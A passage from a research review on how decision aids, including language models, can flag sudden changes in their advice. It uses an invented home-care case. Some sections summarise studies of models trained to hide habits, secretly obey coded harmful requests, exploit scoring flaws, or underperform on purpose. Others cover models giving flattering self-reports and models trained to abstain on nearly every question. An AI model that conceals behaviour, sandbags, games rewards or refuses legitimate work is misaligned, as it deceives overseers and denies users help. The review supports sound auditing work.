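*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) is the closest test of a change notice. Participants watched a software agent play a simple computer game, in which it collected coloured balls and avoided lava. They corrected its moves and then received an updated agent, and went through this cycle five times. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse. One group saw only a text notice that the agent had been updated. The others watched the old and new agents side by side on the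 board where they had given feedback, on a random board, or on a board where the two agents' scores differed most.

Showing the largest difference significantly improved people's ability to tell whether an update had helped or harmed, and reduced their tendency to assume that feedback always helps. This suggests that a flag reading only "the software has been updated" gives too little information. But the group given only a notice could not reject updates, so the experiment cannot show how many bad updates such a notice would have stopped. The researchers also used the correct scores to choose the most revealing board, and a home-care agency does not have correct scores. The agency could instead show staff which clients' hours changed most and let staff judge whether the changes were right.

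### Inconsistent answers from language models

Language models often give reasons along with their answers, so users may notice a contradiction even if it isn't flagged. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers attributed to a fictitious model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

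The last finding is the most relevant but the least secure. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these had arisen naturally, so other features of those three explanations could have contributed to the result. Each contradiction also appeared within a single answer, whereas Ruth's 40 hours are in an older file, so her case manager would probably need a flag to notice the contradiction.

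*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) examined how people respond to seeing that a model's answers to the same question vary. It found no significant effect on mental workload, but by its own account it may have had too few participants to detect one. The result is therefore not evidence that comparing several answers is effortless.

### False alarms and interruptions

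Hospitals have decades of experience with warnings that staff ignore. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of published studies, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. An override can be the right response, such as when the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. But people who often see irrelevant alerts also learn to dismiss the next one without reading it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that primary-care staff became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. If that decline compounds, three extra reminders would reduce acceptance to about a third of its original level.

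Those records cannot separate the effect of false alarms from that of a heavy workload. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a laboratory experiment in which LeClerc and Joslyn separated the two by controlling how many false alarms each participant experienced. Participants used advice from a decision aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. According to Burgeno and Joslyn's summary, giving the probability of freezing increased compliance, and it preserved trust better than reducing false alarms did.

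An agency therefore gains little from adjusting its threshold to remove a few false alarms. It needs a large reduction, which it could get by flagging only unexplained departures. In the invented figures for Ruth's programme, that lowers the share of flags that are false alarms from 91% to 53%. A higher share may be acceptable when the notice goes to an analyst who investigates a few anomalies a year, as with the hospital control charts, but it would be far too high for a message that interrupts every prescription.

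How a notice appears matters as well as how often. A passive notice sits beside the recommendation and lets the user carry on. An interruptive one covers the screen until the user responds, and the strictest kind, a hard stop, blocks the action. In a randomised trial, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that was nearly a hard stop, which appeared when doctors ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong (*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*). Doctors dropped the order in 57% of cases with the alert, compared with 14% under usual practice. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

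The alert in the trial changed far more orders but also delayed necessary care, so it illustrates both sides of the argument about holds. For most departures, a passive flag is better. An interruption makes sense when the departure is large and unexplained and the action is hard to undo, but it should let the doctor proceed at once in an emergency. A strict cap on interruptions, like the attention budget in the grid competition, would keep them rare, but someone would have to decide what happens when an urgent case arrives after the budget has run out.

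### Saying in advance that advice may change

An aid can also state its uncertainty before its advice changes. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues describe an online experiment in which 800 people read an invented announcement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. Some participants read a version that expressed no uncertainty, and others read versions that mentioned or explained it. All then learned that new evidence had overturned the claim. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that people lost less trust in the health authority if it had admitted uncertainty beforehand.

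*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result from an experiment on vaccine effectiveness. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* extends this to software, reporting that trust in an artificial agent fell less after bad advice if the advice had come with a measure of uncertainty. Communicating uncertainty also seems to carry little risk. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust, and no significant effect in 23 of them.

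However, the wording has to be good, and numbers help only if they are reliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* found that a general remark that uncertainty exists reduced the perceived trustworthiness of information more than a numerical range did. In the first of Burgeno and Joslyn's 2020 experiments, half of the participants also saw a probability of heavy snow, but heavy snow fell half the time regardless of the probability shown, and the figures had no significant effect. The 2023 experiment used realistic probabilities, which raised trust.

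All of these studies measure trust, but more trust is not always better. If Ruth's figure is wrong, her case manager should trust it less. Admitting uncertainty could preserve people's confidence in an aid that has developed a serious fault, so it cannot replace flagging the departure from the aid's past recommendations.

### What a flag should contain

A flag for Ruth's March assessment might read:

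> **The recommendation is 10 hours a week. The last four were all 40.**
> This is a cut of 30 hours (75%).
> Since December, the entry for "Getting from bed to chair" has changed from "needs help" to blank. [Open the assessment]
> Among similar changes reviewed last year, 47 in 100 were errors.
> Current care ends on 31 March unless someone enters a decision.

Experiments support some of these lines better than others.

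| Part of the flag | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Old and new advice together | Indirect. Solomon and colleagues found that a well-chosen comparison helps people judge updates, and Burgeno and Joslyn found that people can use two successive forecasts |
| Size of the change | Weak. Numbers work better than vague words for uncertainty, but nobody appears to have tested this for the size of a departure |
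| Inputs that changed, with a link to the record | Indirect and mixed. Sources helped Kim's participants reject wrong answers, but the Imperial doctors did not look more at explanations or charts |
| Chance of an error | Moderate, from weather forecasts, and only when the figure is reliable |
| Time left to decide | None. The case for it rests on events such as the New Orleans power cut |

The Imperial doctors' behaviour is a reason for the flag itself to name the input that changed. People who do not go back to the chart after seeing a dangerous dose may not open a file to look for a blank page either. The flag should list only the inputs that affected the result, because a long list would hide the important one. If no input changed, the flag should show that and give the date of the latest data, in case the record has stopped updating, as happened in Ohio in 2003.

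A new programme should not state a chance of error until it can estimate one from its own reviews, because an invented percentage would look as authoritative as a real one.

Researchers could test the complete flag by extending the Imperial simulation so that each doctor receives several recommendations for the same patient. The last would differ sharply from the earlier ones, sometimes because the patient had changed and sometimes because of a fault, and half of the doctors would see a flag. The test should count both the faults doctors catch and the sound changes they reject, because a flag that made them reject every unusual recommendation would catch all the faults but also block the sound changes. The test would also need more doctors, because the original simulation had only 76 faulty recommendations in total. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 83% to 92% in the share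 of faults caught, each group would need about 210, and more if each doctor saw several.

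## Tests of whether language models give steady advice and can report their own changes

Before anyone tests a flag on doctors, it would help to know how often a language model's advice changes when the facts of the case stay the same. Researchers measure this by asking a model the same question repeatedly, or by rewording it without changing the facts. If the advice differs, the facts of the case don't explain the change. Whether the model could write the flag itself depends on how well it can report its own behaviour.

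### The same odds in different words

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, built FRAMEBENCH-HPS, a set of 2,880 prompts. It contains 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, such as whether to start a treatment. Each decision comes with four chances of success (20, 40, 60 and 80%), and each chance is worded in three ways. The gain wording gives the chance of success, the loss wording gives the chance of not succeeding, and the neutral wording gives the chance of success without upbeat language. A 60% chance of success is the same as a 40% chance of no success, so the advice should be the same for both.

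Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" under a gain wording and a loss wording. Their answers differed between the two wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%), but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 (0.63%). The most common change, in 1,301 cases, was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. In another 681 cases, "yes" became "uncertain".

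An auditor who counted only complete reversals would therefore report a rate below 1% and miss 98% of the changes. The smaller changes matter if an aid passes its uncertain cases to a person. For example, the aid might give a definite "no" for a patient whose file mentions an 80% failure rate but refer a patient whose file mentions a 20% success rate to a human reviewer.

The loss wording also made the models rate the same action as riskier, by 0.285 points on a five-point scale. The shift was largest at a 20% chance of success (0.535 points) and smallest at 80% (0.109). Three people who rated a sample of the answers without knowing the wording also found the loss versions more alarming.

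GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in 63% of comparisons, while the other six models did so in 22% to 33%. These rates are a poor guide to choosing a model. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 23% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 33%. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style, the order reversed, with 32% for Claude and 14% for Gemini.

They tried two remedies on those 32 scenarios. One added both probabilities to every prompt, as in "60% chance of success, 40% chance of no success". This reduced changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%. The other instructed the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them, which reduced changes only to 22.8%. The first remedy worked much better, and ordinary software can apply it before the case reaches the model. Ruth's agency could do the same with its assessments, putting "manages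 alone four days a week" and "needs help three days a week" into one standard form.

Neither remedy makes the advice right. Most of the scenarios have no single correct answer, and the study measured only whether the answers agreed.

### Asking the same question ten times

In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 requests for security and privacy advice from real chatbot conversations and put each one to five models ten times. Three of the models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7) also scored every answer, including their own, against a quality checklist and picked out the sentences that addressed each item. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest average score, so the researchers averaged the scores from all three. Another program then compared the selected sentences for all 45 pairs of a model's ten answers to a question,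 and scored how far the answers in each pair supported each other.

| Model | Questions answered consistently | Average quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT 5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

Llama 4 was the steadiest model but gave the worst advice. It wrongly claimed that Google Workspace can delete inactive accounts automatically, and it once mistook "dox", which means publishing someone's private details, for the antibiotic doxycycline. Two answers could also conflict even when both scored at least 9 out of 10. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude 4.7 said in one run that HTTPS guarantees two things and in another that it guarantees only encryption.

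The test for consistency was lenient. A question counted as consistent if the 45 pairs formed from its ten answers scored above 0.5 on average. If nine answers agreed perfectly and the tenth contradicted them all, only nine pairs would conflict and the question would easily pass, even though one user in ten would have received the opposite advice. The commercial models also had web search switched on, so some of their variation may have come from different search results.

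The best recent evidence on financial advice is more about the effect of irrelevant details than about whether a model answers a repeated question the same way. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) collected requests for advice from about 950 American adults and gave them to GPT-5.2. It added a label such as "I am a man" to the requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. The model recommended putting more money into diversified share funds when the label was male, even though the requests were otherwise identical. This effect accounted for about a third of the gap between its advice to men and to women. The rest came from differences in what men and women asked for. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

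The effect of the gender label is too small for a flag on individual cases to catch. It shows up only when someone runs many requests with and without the label. The study doesn't show how often one saver would see advice reverse from one year to the next, because its simulation used a different person's request each year. It cites Rumpf and colleagues, who found substantial randomness in the portfolios that language models recommend.

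### Separating chance from a real shift

Running the same prompt repeatedly shows how often answers differ by chance, which provides a baseline for judging other differences. In the conversational version of FRAMEBENCH-HPS, answers to an identical prompt disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers across the two wordings disagreed in 34.3%, a gap of 27 points that chance does not explain.

There is an exact reason for subtracting one from the other. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that fall in a given category under one wording, and *q* the share under the other. If the runs are independent, then

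disagreement across wordings − average disagreement within a wording = ½ × the sum of (*p* − *q*)² over all categories.

Suppose a model answers "uncertain" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time under the gain wording, but "uncertain" 20% of the time and "no" 80% of the time under the loss wording. Two runs disagree 18% of the time within the gain wording and 32% within the loss wording, an average of 25%. Two runs with different wordings disagree 74% of the time. This is 49 percentage points above the average, which equals ½ × (0.7² + 0.7²). If the wording had no effect, *p* would equal *q* in every category and the difference would be zero, however much the model's answers varied between runs.

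With only a few runs, an estimate of this quantity will rarely be exactly zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses a method from laboratory measurement to address this. The tester first compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. The tester then changes the model by a known amount to find the smallest shift the test can detect.

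Kaplan also insists that a finding of "no change" should state how much change the test could have missed. If an agency reruns 300 old files after an update and no recommendation changes, the update could still alter up to about 1% of recommendations (at 95% confidence). For an agency with 20,000 clients, that is up to about 200 people.

For an abrupt departure such as Ruth's, both the file and the software may have changed between the two recommendations. The agency can separate these by running both files through both versions. Here are invented results from 20 runs of each combination:

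| | Ruth's December file | Ruth's March file |
|---|---|---|
| December's software | 40 hours in 19 runs | 40 hours in 18 runs |
| March's software | 10 hours in 17 runs | 10 hours in 18 runs |

The software caused this drop, because the March version also recommends 10 hours for the December file. If both versions had recommended 40 hours for the December file and 10 for the March one, the agency would need to look for the cause in the assessment. If every combination of version and file had given a mix of 40s and 10s, Ruth's hours would have depended on chance in December too.

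The agency needs the old version to fill in the top row, but the provider may have withdrawn it or changed it without notice. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Without the old version, the agency can still compare the new one's output with the December recommendations on record, preferably for many clients. *RADE* recommends testing updates on a fresh set of unusual cases as well as a permanent one, since an update may behave well on familiar files and badly on new ones.

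*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment that ran two models 20 or 30 times on each prompt. Some runs used an identical prompt, some changed the wording slightly, and others included the model's previous answer. The last condition matters for an aid that reads its own past advice, because a model given "40, 40, 40, 40" in Ruth's file may recommend 40 again merely by copying. Running the March file with and without the history would show whether this happens.

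The tester should also vary how much the model reasons before answering. Kaplan further trained two small models on medical advice, part of it subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning first. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on sound advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An agency could therefore install a damaged update in January and see the advice change only after shortening the reasoning in March to save money. Anyone looking for the cause in March's records would find only that seemingly harmless change.

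### Training a model to be steady

Developers can also train a model to give the same advice to equivalent requests. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) did this with a small model, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They used group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that scores a group of answers, then makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

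The groups here contained pairs of real questions about jobs and investments that differed only in the gender of the person asking. The reward was

*R* = *αH* + *βF*, with *α* + *β* = 1.

*H* is the entropy of the answer's text, which measures how varied its symbols are. The researchers use it as a stand-in for how informative the answer is. *F* is close to 1 when the male and female versions have similar entropy, and falls as the gap between their entropies grows. The weights *α* and *β* set the balance between informativeness and consistency.

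For job questions, average entropy before training was 4.56 for the male versions and 4.62 for the female ones. Afterwards it was 4.56 for both. For investment questions, the gap shrank from 0.21 to 0.03. This is weak evidence that the training worked, because neither original gap was statistically significant. The gap grew on some individual questions. One about giving up a government pension for a higher salary had almost no gap before training and a significant one afterwards, though this can happen by chance when researchers test dozens of questions.

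The bigger weakness is that entropy doesn't measure the meaning of the advice. "Continue the drug, don't stop" and "stop the drug, don't continue" contain the same words, so they have the same entropy, and this reward would score them as perfectly consistent. A measure of meaning would fix that, but the reward also has no term for correctness. Suppose a model answers equivalent versions of a case correctly 60% of the time. It could get the maximum consistency reward by always giving the correct answer or by always giving the wrong one.

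Settling on the wrong answer would also remove a useful warning. Before training, ten runs of that case would all agree less than 1% of the time, so a reviewer who ran it ten times would almost certainly see conflicting answers. After training, all ten runs could give the same wrong answer, and a monitor that looks for departures would find none. Consistency training should therefore include a correctness check wherever one exists.

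It also depends on someone deciding which differences are irrelevant. Prabhune and colleagues accept that medical advice should vary with facts such as pregnancy. In home care, a developer who grouped files that have a skipped page with files marked "needs no help" would train the model to make Ruth's error every time.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model that could reliably foresee its own behaviour might warn users before its advice went wrong. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can foresee their behaviour, using nine sets of tests on matters such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. They tested six small or medium-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each of the leading models with and without reasoning, which made 12 entries in total.

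One of the tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A model may do this more often in some subjects than in others, such as law compared with chemistry, so the researchers measured the rate in each subject and asked the model to predict it. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they show no such relationship. Llama 3.3 wrongly predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, so its predictions didn't distinguish between subjects.

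| What the model saw | Its prediction about itself | A comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| Its own measured record in other situations | +0.19 | +0.28 for an outside analyst with the same record |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

Even the best self-prediction in the table is weak, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. A model shown the exact questions predicted its behaviour no better when asked about itself (0.24) than when asked about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), as the difference is within the margin of error. Other models' predictions about themselves matched its behaviour better than its own predictions did, with a correlation of 0.35. The models seem to have a reasonable idea of how AI assistants behave, but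 to know little about how they themselves differ from other assistants.

The outside analyst, another language model called Claude Sonnet 4, made better use of a model's record than that model did, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. So the useful information was in the record, and having produced the behaviour gave the model no advantage in reading it.

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. On six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the rate for AI agents in general. If Ruth's agency asked its model how often it would cut a client's care without good reason, a low answer should not reassure the agency.

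Larger models didn't detectably improve, although the margin of error allows for a small gain. Some of the leading models behaved so uniformly well on the more complex tests that there was no variation to predict. Blandfort and Pawar couldn't rule out that these models had recognised the public tests.

They also trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviours in the records, but the training also changed those behaviours. For example, a model that used to give in 30% of the time might learn to report "30%" but start giving in only 20% of the time, so its report would describe its behaviour before training. The gains in prediction did not carry over to other kinds of behaviour.

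### Training a model to describe its habits

Other researchers have had more success asking a model to describe a specific habit that recent training has given it.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a known habit, such as playing down fire risks, into each of hundreds of copies of one model. They then train an adapter, a small, removable set of extra weights, to get each copy to describe its own habit when asked. A second stage of training rewards accurate descriptions over plausible but invented ones. An auditor can then attach the adapter to a new version of the model whose habits are unknown.

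Researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with worrying habits and extra training to conceal them. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses. One of the guesses was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter also worked on some models unlike any in its training, exposing seven of nine that secretly obeyed harmful requests written in code. A model trained to exploit the flaws in a scoring system reported 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter, up from two without it, but never mentioned the aim behind them.

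False reports are the main problem. For two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0% of answers mentioned such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of answers from comparable models that didn't do it. If 1 model in 100 deliberately underperforms, a single answer mentioning it raises the probability that the model does so to only about 2%. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter tends to invent habits for models that have none of the kinds in its training set. The adapter also reports old habits less often than new ones. It correctly described two habits 22–26% of the time when they were added after its training, but only 8–10% of the time when the original model already had them. A long-standing error in Ruth's hours would therefore be harder to expose than a recent one.

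Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a separate adapter for each model they audit. They run the model on examples from its recent training and on ordinary prompts, and use the average difference in its internal activity as a signature of the new habit. They then train the adapter to keep this signature active while the model answers general questions about itself. An additional training term stops the model from performing the habit instead of describing it, so a model that switches to French, for example, should say so rather than answer in French.

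The comparison of the two methods used eight versions of one model, seven with hidden habits and one without. Each question counted as a success if at least one of five answers described the right behaviour. The new method succeeded on 66% of questions, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. It also reduced the share of answers that named a wrong habit from 59% to 29%, although checks by independent raters suggested a smaller improvement. The introspection adapter's results were erratic. It always detected a habit of inserting French phrases but never one of switching entirely to French.

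The adapter's reports seem to reflect what the model has learned, rather than repeat what is in the training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked this by auditing one model at several points in its training. Early on, when the model had seen the data but hardly learned the habit, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report. Once it had learned the habit, more than half did. However, an auditor needs both the model's weights and its training data, and a home-care agency that rents a commercial model normally has neither.

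### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that follows its main answer with a "confession" about that specific answer rather than its general habits. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate reward scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting to cheating doesn't lower the reward for the main answer, so the model has nothing to gain by hiding it.

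In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases on average. The share of breaches it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions, and would be about 9% if it did so in half of cases and 44% if it did so in a tenth. False confessions appear to be less of a concern. According to *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model that has behaved well usually either reports that correctly or doesn't raise the matter, even before it is trained to confess.

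The method has worked on tests outside its training, but unevenly. Training made most kinds of confession more complete, but confessions of deliberate underperformance seemed to get worse. In most of those cases, the model admitted to wrong answers without giving its motive. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward, because a model that has cheated can point to where it did so. That argument is weaker when the honest report would be hard to check.

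The important finding for an agency is that nearly all the missed breaches came from confusion rather than concealment. Either the model had failed to detect its mistake or the instructions were ambiguous. A model that reads Ruth's blank page as "needs no help" is confused in the same way, so it could honestly report no breach.

Confessions also involve retraining the model that gives the advice, which could in principle change the advice. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest reviewer in a separate adapter that stays off while the model writes its main answer. Kutsyk and Zieliński report that this reviewer detected 96% of cases in one auditing exercise.

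### What a departure flag needs

These results need not contradict each other, because the studies set different tasks and the information needed for each task is in a different place. In one study, models showed almost no self-knowledge, while in the others they revealed habits they had learned to hide.

| Task | Where the information is | How well models do |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how often the model will behave a certain way | Spread across its behaviour in many situations | Poorly, and no better than a guess about AI in general |
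| Describe a habit that training has added | In the change to the model's weights | Often well with a trained adapter, but with many false reports |
| Compare today's advice with past advice | In a log outside the model | The studies above didn't test this, but software can do it exactly when the advice is a number |

A departure flag relies on comparing a new recommendation with the log, which requires no self-knowledge. To find that 10 hours is 30 below the last four recommendations, software has to look up five numbers and subtract. The rate of false alarms depends on the chosen limit, not on how accurately a model reports its own changes. Blandfort and Pawar similarly suggest that a system able to look up its own behavioural record could describe itself accurately without introspection.

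Advice in prose is harder to compare than numerical advice. A reader can see that "reduce the dose slowly" and "stop by Friday" differ, but the difference can't be calculated by subtraction. The simplest remedy is to make the aid fill in separate fields for the drug, the dose and the date. If that isn't possible, a second language model can judge whether two pieces of advice conflict. Kaplan points out that this judge doesn't have to be perfect, since most of its biases cancel out when it rates the advice before and after a change. That holds only if the judge stays the same. If an agency updates the adviser and the judge together, it can't tell which update changed the ratings.

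The flag should also give a reason, but the model's explanation can repeat the error behind the advice. Changing one input and running the case again is a better way to find the reason. If the software replaces March's blank entry with December's "needs help" and the recommendation returns to 40 hours, the blank caused the drop. The model can then state that result in the flag.

Trained self-reports are more useful for examining an update than for flagging a single case. If an adapter produced the report "I count help from neighbours as care", the agency or its supplier could test that claim on a few hundred files before the update reached any client. A false report would waste some testing time but wouldn't delay anyone's care. But the adapters would probably miss a change to the standing instructions in the prompt, because their developers built them to find changes in a model's weights.

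## Training, rules and audits for flagging, abstention and escalation

Software can detect the departure in Ruth's case by subtracting 10 from 40, but somebody still has to decide what the aid does next. Developers can train the model to abstain when it is unsure, write instructions into its prompt, or put a separate program between the model and the case manager. Regulators set minimum duties for some of these systems, and an agency can audit whether the arrangement works.

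### Making a wrong answer cost more than none

Many tests give a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model trained on such scores learns to guess rather than abstain, because a guess sometimes earns a point.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) removes this incentive with a scoring rule that turns Chow's rule into a reward. The developer chooses a confidence threshold, τ. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ, and abstention scores zero. With τ at 0.85, a model with a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.05 for answering, so it should answer. At 80%, the expected score is −0.05, so it should abstain.

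*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives an equivalent formula. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses λ, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds λ / (1 + λ). The earlier thresholds for Ruth, 87.5% for cutting her hours and 50% for keeping them, correspond to a λ of 7 for wrongly cutting the hours and 1 for wrongly keeping them.

Using the same penalty for every error can't produce both thresholds. *TIAR* (2026) notes that a common scheme, which gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, sets the threshold at 50% for every question. An aid that followed this scheme perfectly would recommend cutting Ruth's care when it was 51% sure. *TIAR* proposes varying the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question, but a home-care aid also needs a penalty that varies with the harm a mistake would do.

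### How abstention training fails

Terven and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can cancel the penalty for wrong answers when it compares several responses to the same question. Suppose a model gives four answers, two right and two wrong. With the threshold τ at 0.65, each right answer earns 0.35 and each wrong one loses 0.65. With τ at 0.85, each right answer earns 0.15 and each wrong one loses 0.85. The gap between right and wrong is one point in both cases, so the model learns the same thing. The threshold affects the comparison only if at least one of the four responses is an abstention.

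The opposite problem is worse, because if all four responses are abstentions, they all score zero and the model gets no signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse. *KARL* (2026) reports that models under a fixed three-way reward quickly abstained more, and often ended up abstaining on every question. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small model abstained on 3% of mathematics problems before training and on about 99% after training with either of two reward schemes. Three modified versions of those schemes kept the rate below 1%.

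Developers also can't rely on changing the reward for abstaining to adjust abstention gradually. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a series of training runs in which a wrong answer always scored −1. When abstention also scored −1, the models answered nearly everything. When it scored −0.9, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly, and raising the score further, even to 0, made little difference. An agency that asked its supplier for slightly more caution might therefore get an aid that sends most cases back to staff.

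Terven and colleagues had more success training a separate selector to decide which answers to release than changing the answering model's reinforcement learning. They tested both approaches on trivia questions with Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The reinforcement learning changes gave inconsistent results across repeated runs. The selector released 31 answers per 100 questions, compared with 20 for a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence, and the share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23% to 14.5%.

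The improvement did not transfer well to a second set of questions, where the selector still beat the simpler filter but scored worse than a system that never answers. A selector fitted to one state's clients could also fail in another state, so each agency would have to check it on its own cases.

Marking errors are a further obstacle to training. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses, including 62 that automatic marking had counted as wrong, and found that 40 of those 62 were right. The sample wasn't random, so it doesn't give the overall error rate. But training on such marks would teach a model to withhold good answers, and the problem is likely to be worse in home care, where nobody has an answer key.

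### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets, which included questions with missing details, false premises or no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models had identified a problem as unsolvable, although they still answered it.

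Models have improved since then, at least on factual questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged for abstentions. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the benchmark started in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 now has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This means that, of the questions Gemini 4 Argon didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 4% instead of abstaining.

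Two models can have the same combined score even if one gives many more wrong answers, which matters when actions are irreversible. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 68 questions in 100 right and 16 wrong scores 52, and so does one that gets 54 right and 2 wrong. An agency that cuts people's care should prefer the second model, though someone who wants help with a quiz might prefer the first.

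*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from medical multiple-choice questions, some with a crucial detail removed and some with an added option to abstain. Even very accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Adding the option generally increased their uncertainty and abstention far more than removing the detail did. A home-care form should therefore include a box for "cannot tell from this file", but the agency can't assume the model will tick it for the right files.

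Doctors seem to use the option to abstain more selectively than language models do. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marking answers abstained more as the questions got harder. The relationship between difficulty and abstention varied from one language model to another.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) comes closest to testing the choice that a decision aid faces. Yang and Wu gave three models a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the record for each of 50 synthetic patients, which made 200 situations. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. At least two of them chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for another fact in half of the cases where it already had the complete record, while GPT did so in 2%.

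Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two options, to diagnose or abstain, and compared the results:

| Qwen's result with two options | Number | After adding the options to ask and defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 43 no longer ended in a right diagnosis |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 14 ended in a right diagnosis or a referral |
| Abstention | 63 | 15 ended in a right diagnosis |

The reported percentages imply that right diagnoses fell from 105 to 78, while wrong ones fell only from 32 to 30. Since the new options prevented 14 of the original wrong diagnoses, they must also have led to at least 12 new wrong ones. Asking for information did not clearly help either. Qwen went on to make a diagnosis in 68% of cases when it chose the question and 57% when the researchers revealed a random fact, but its diagnoses were right about as often (65% and 67%).

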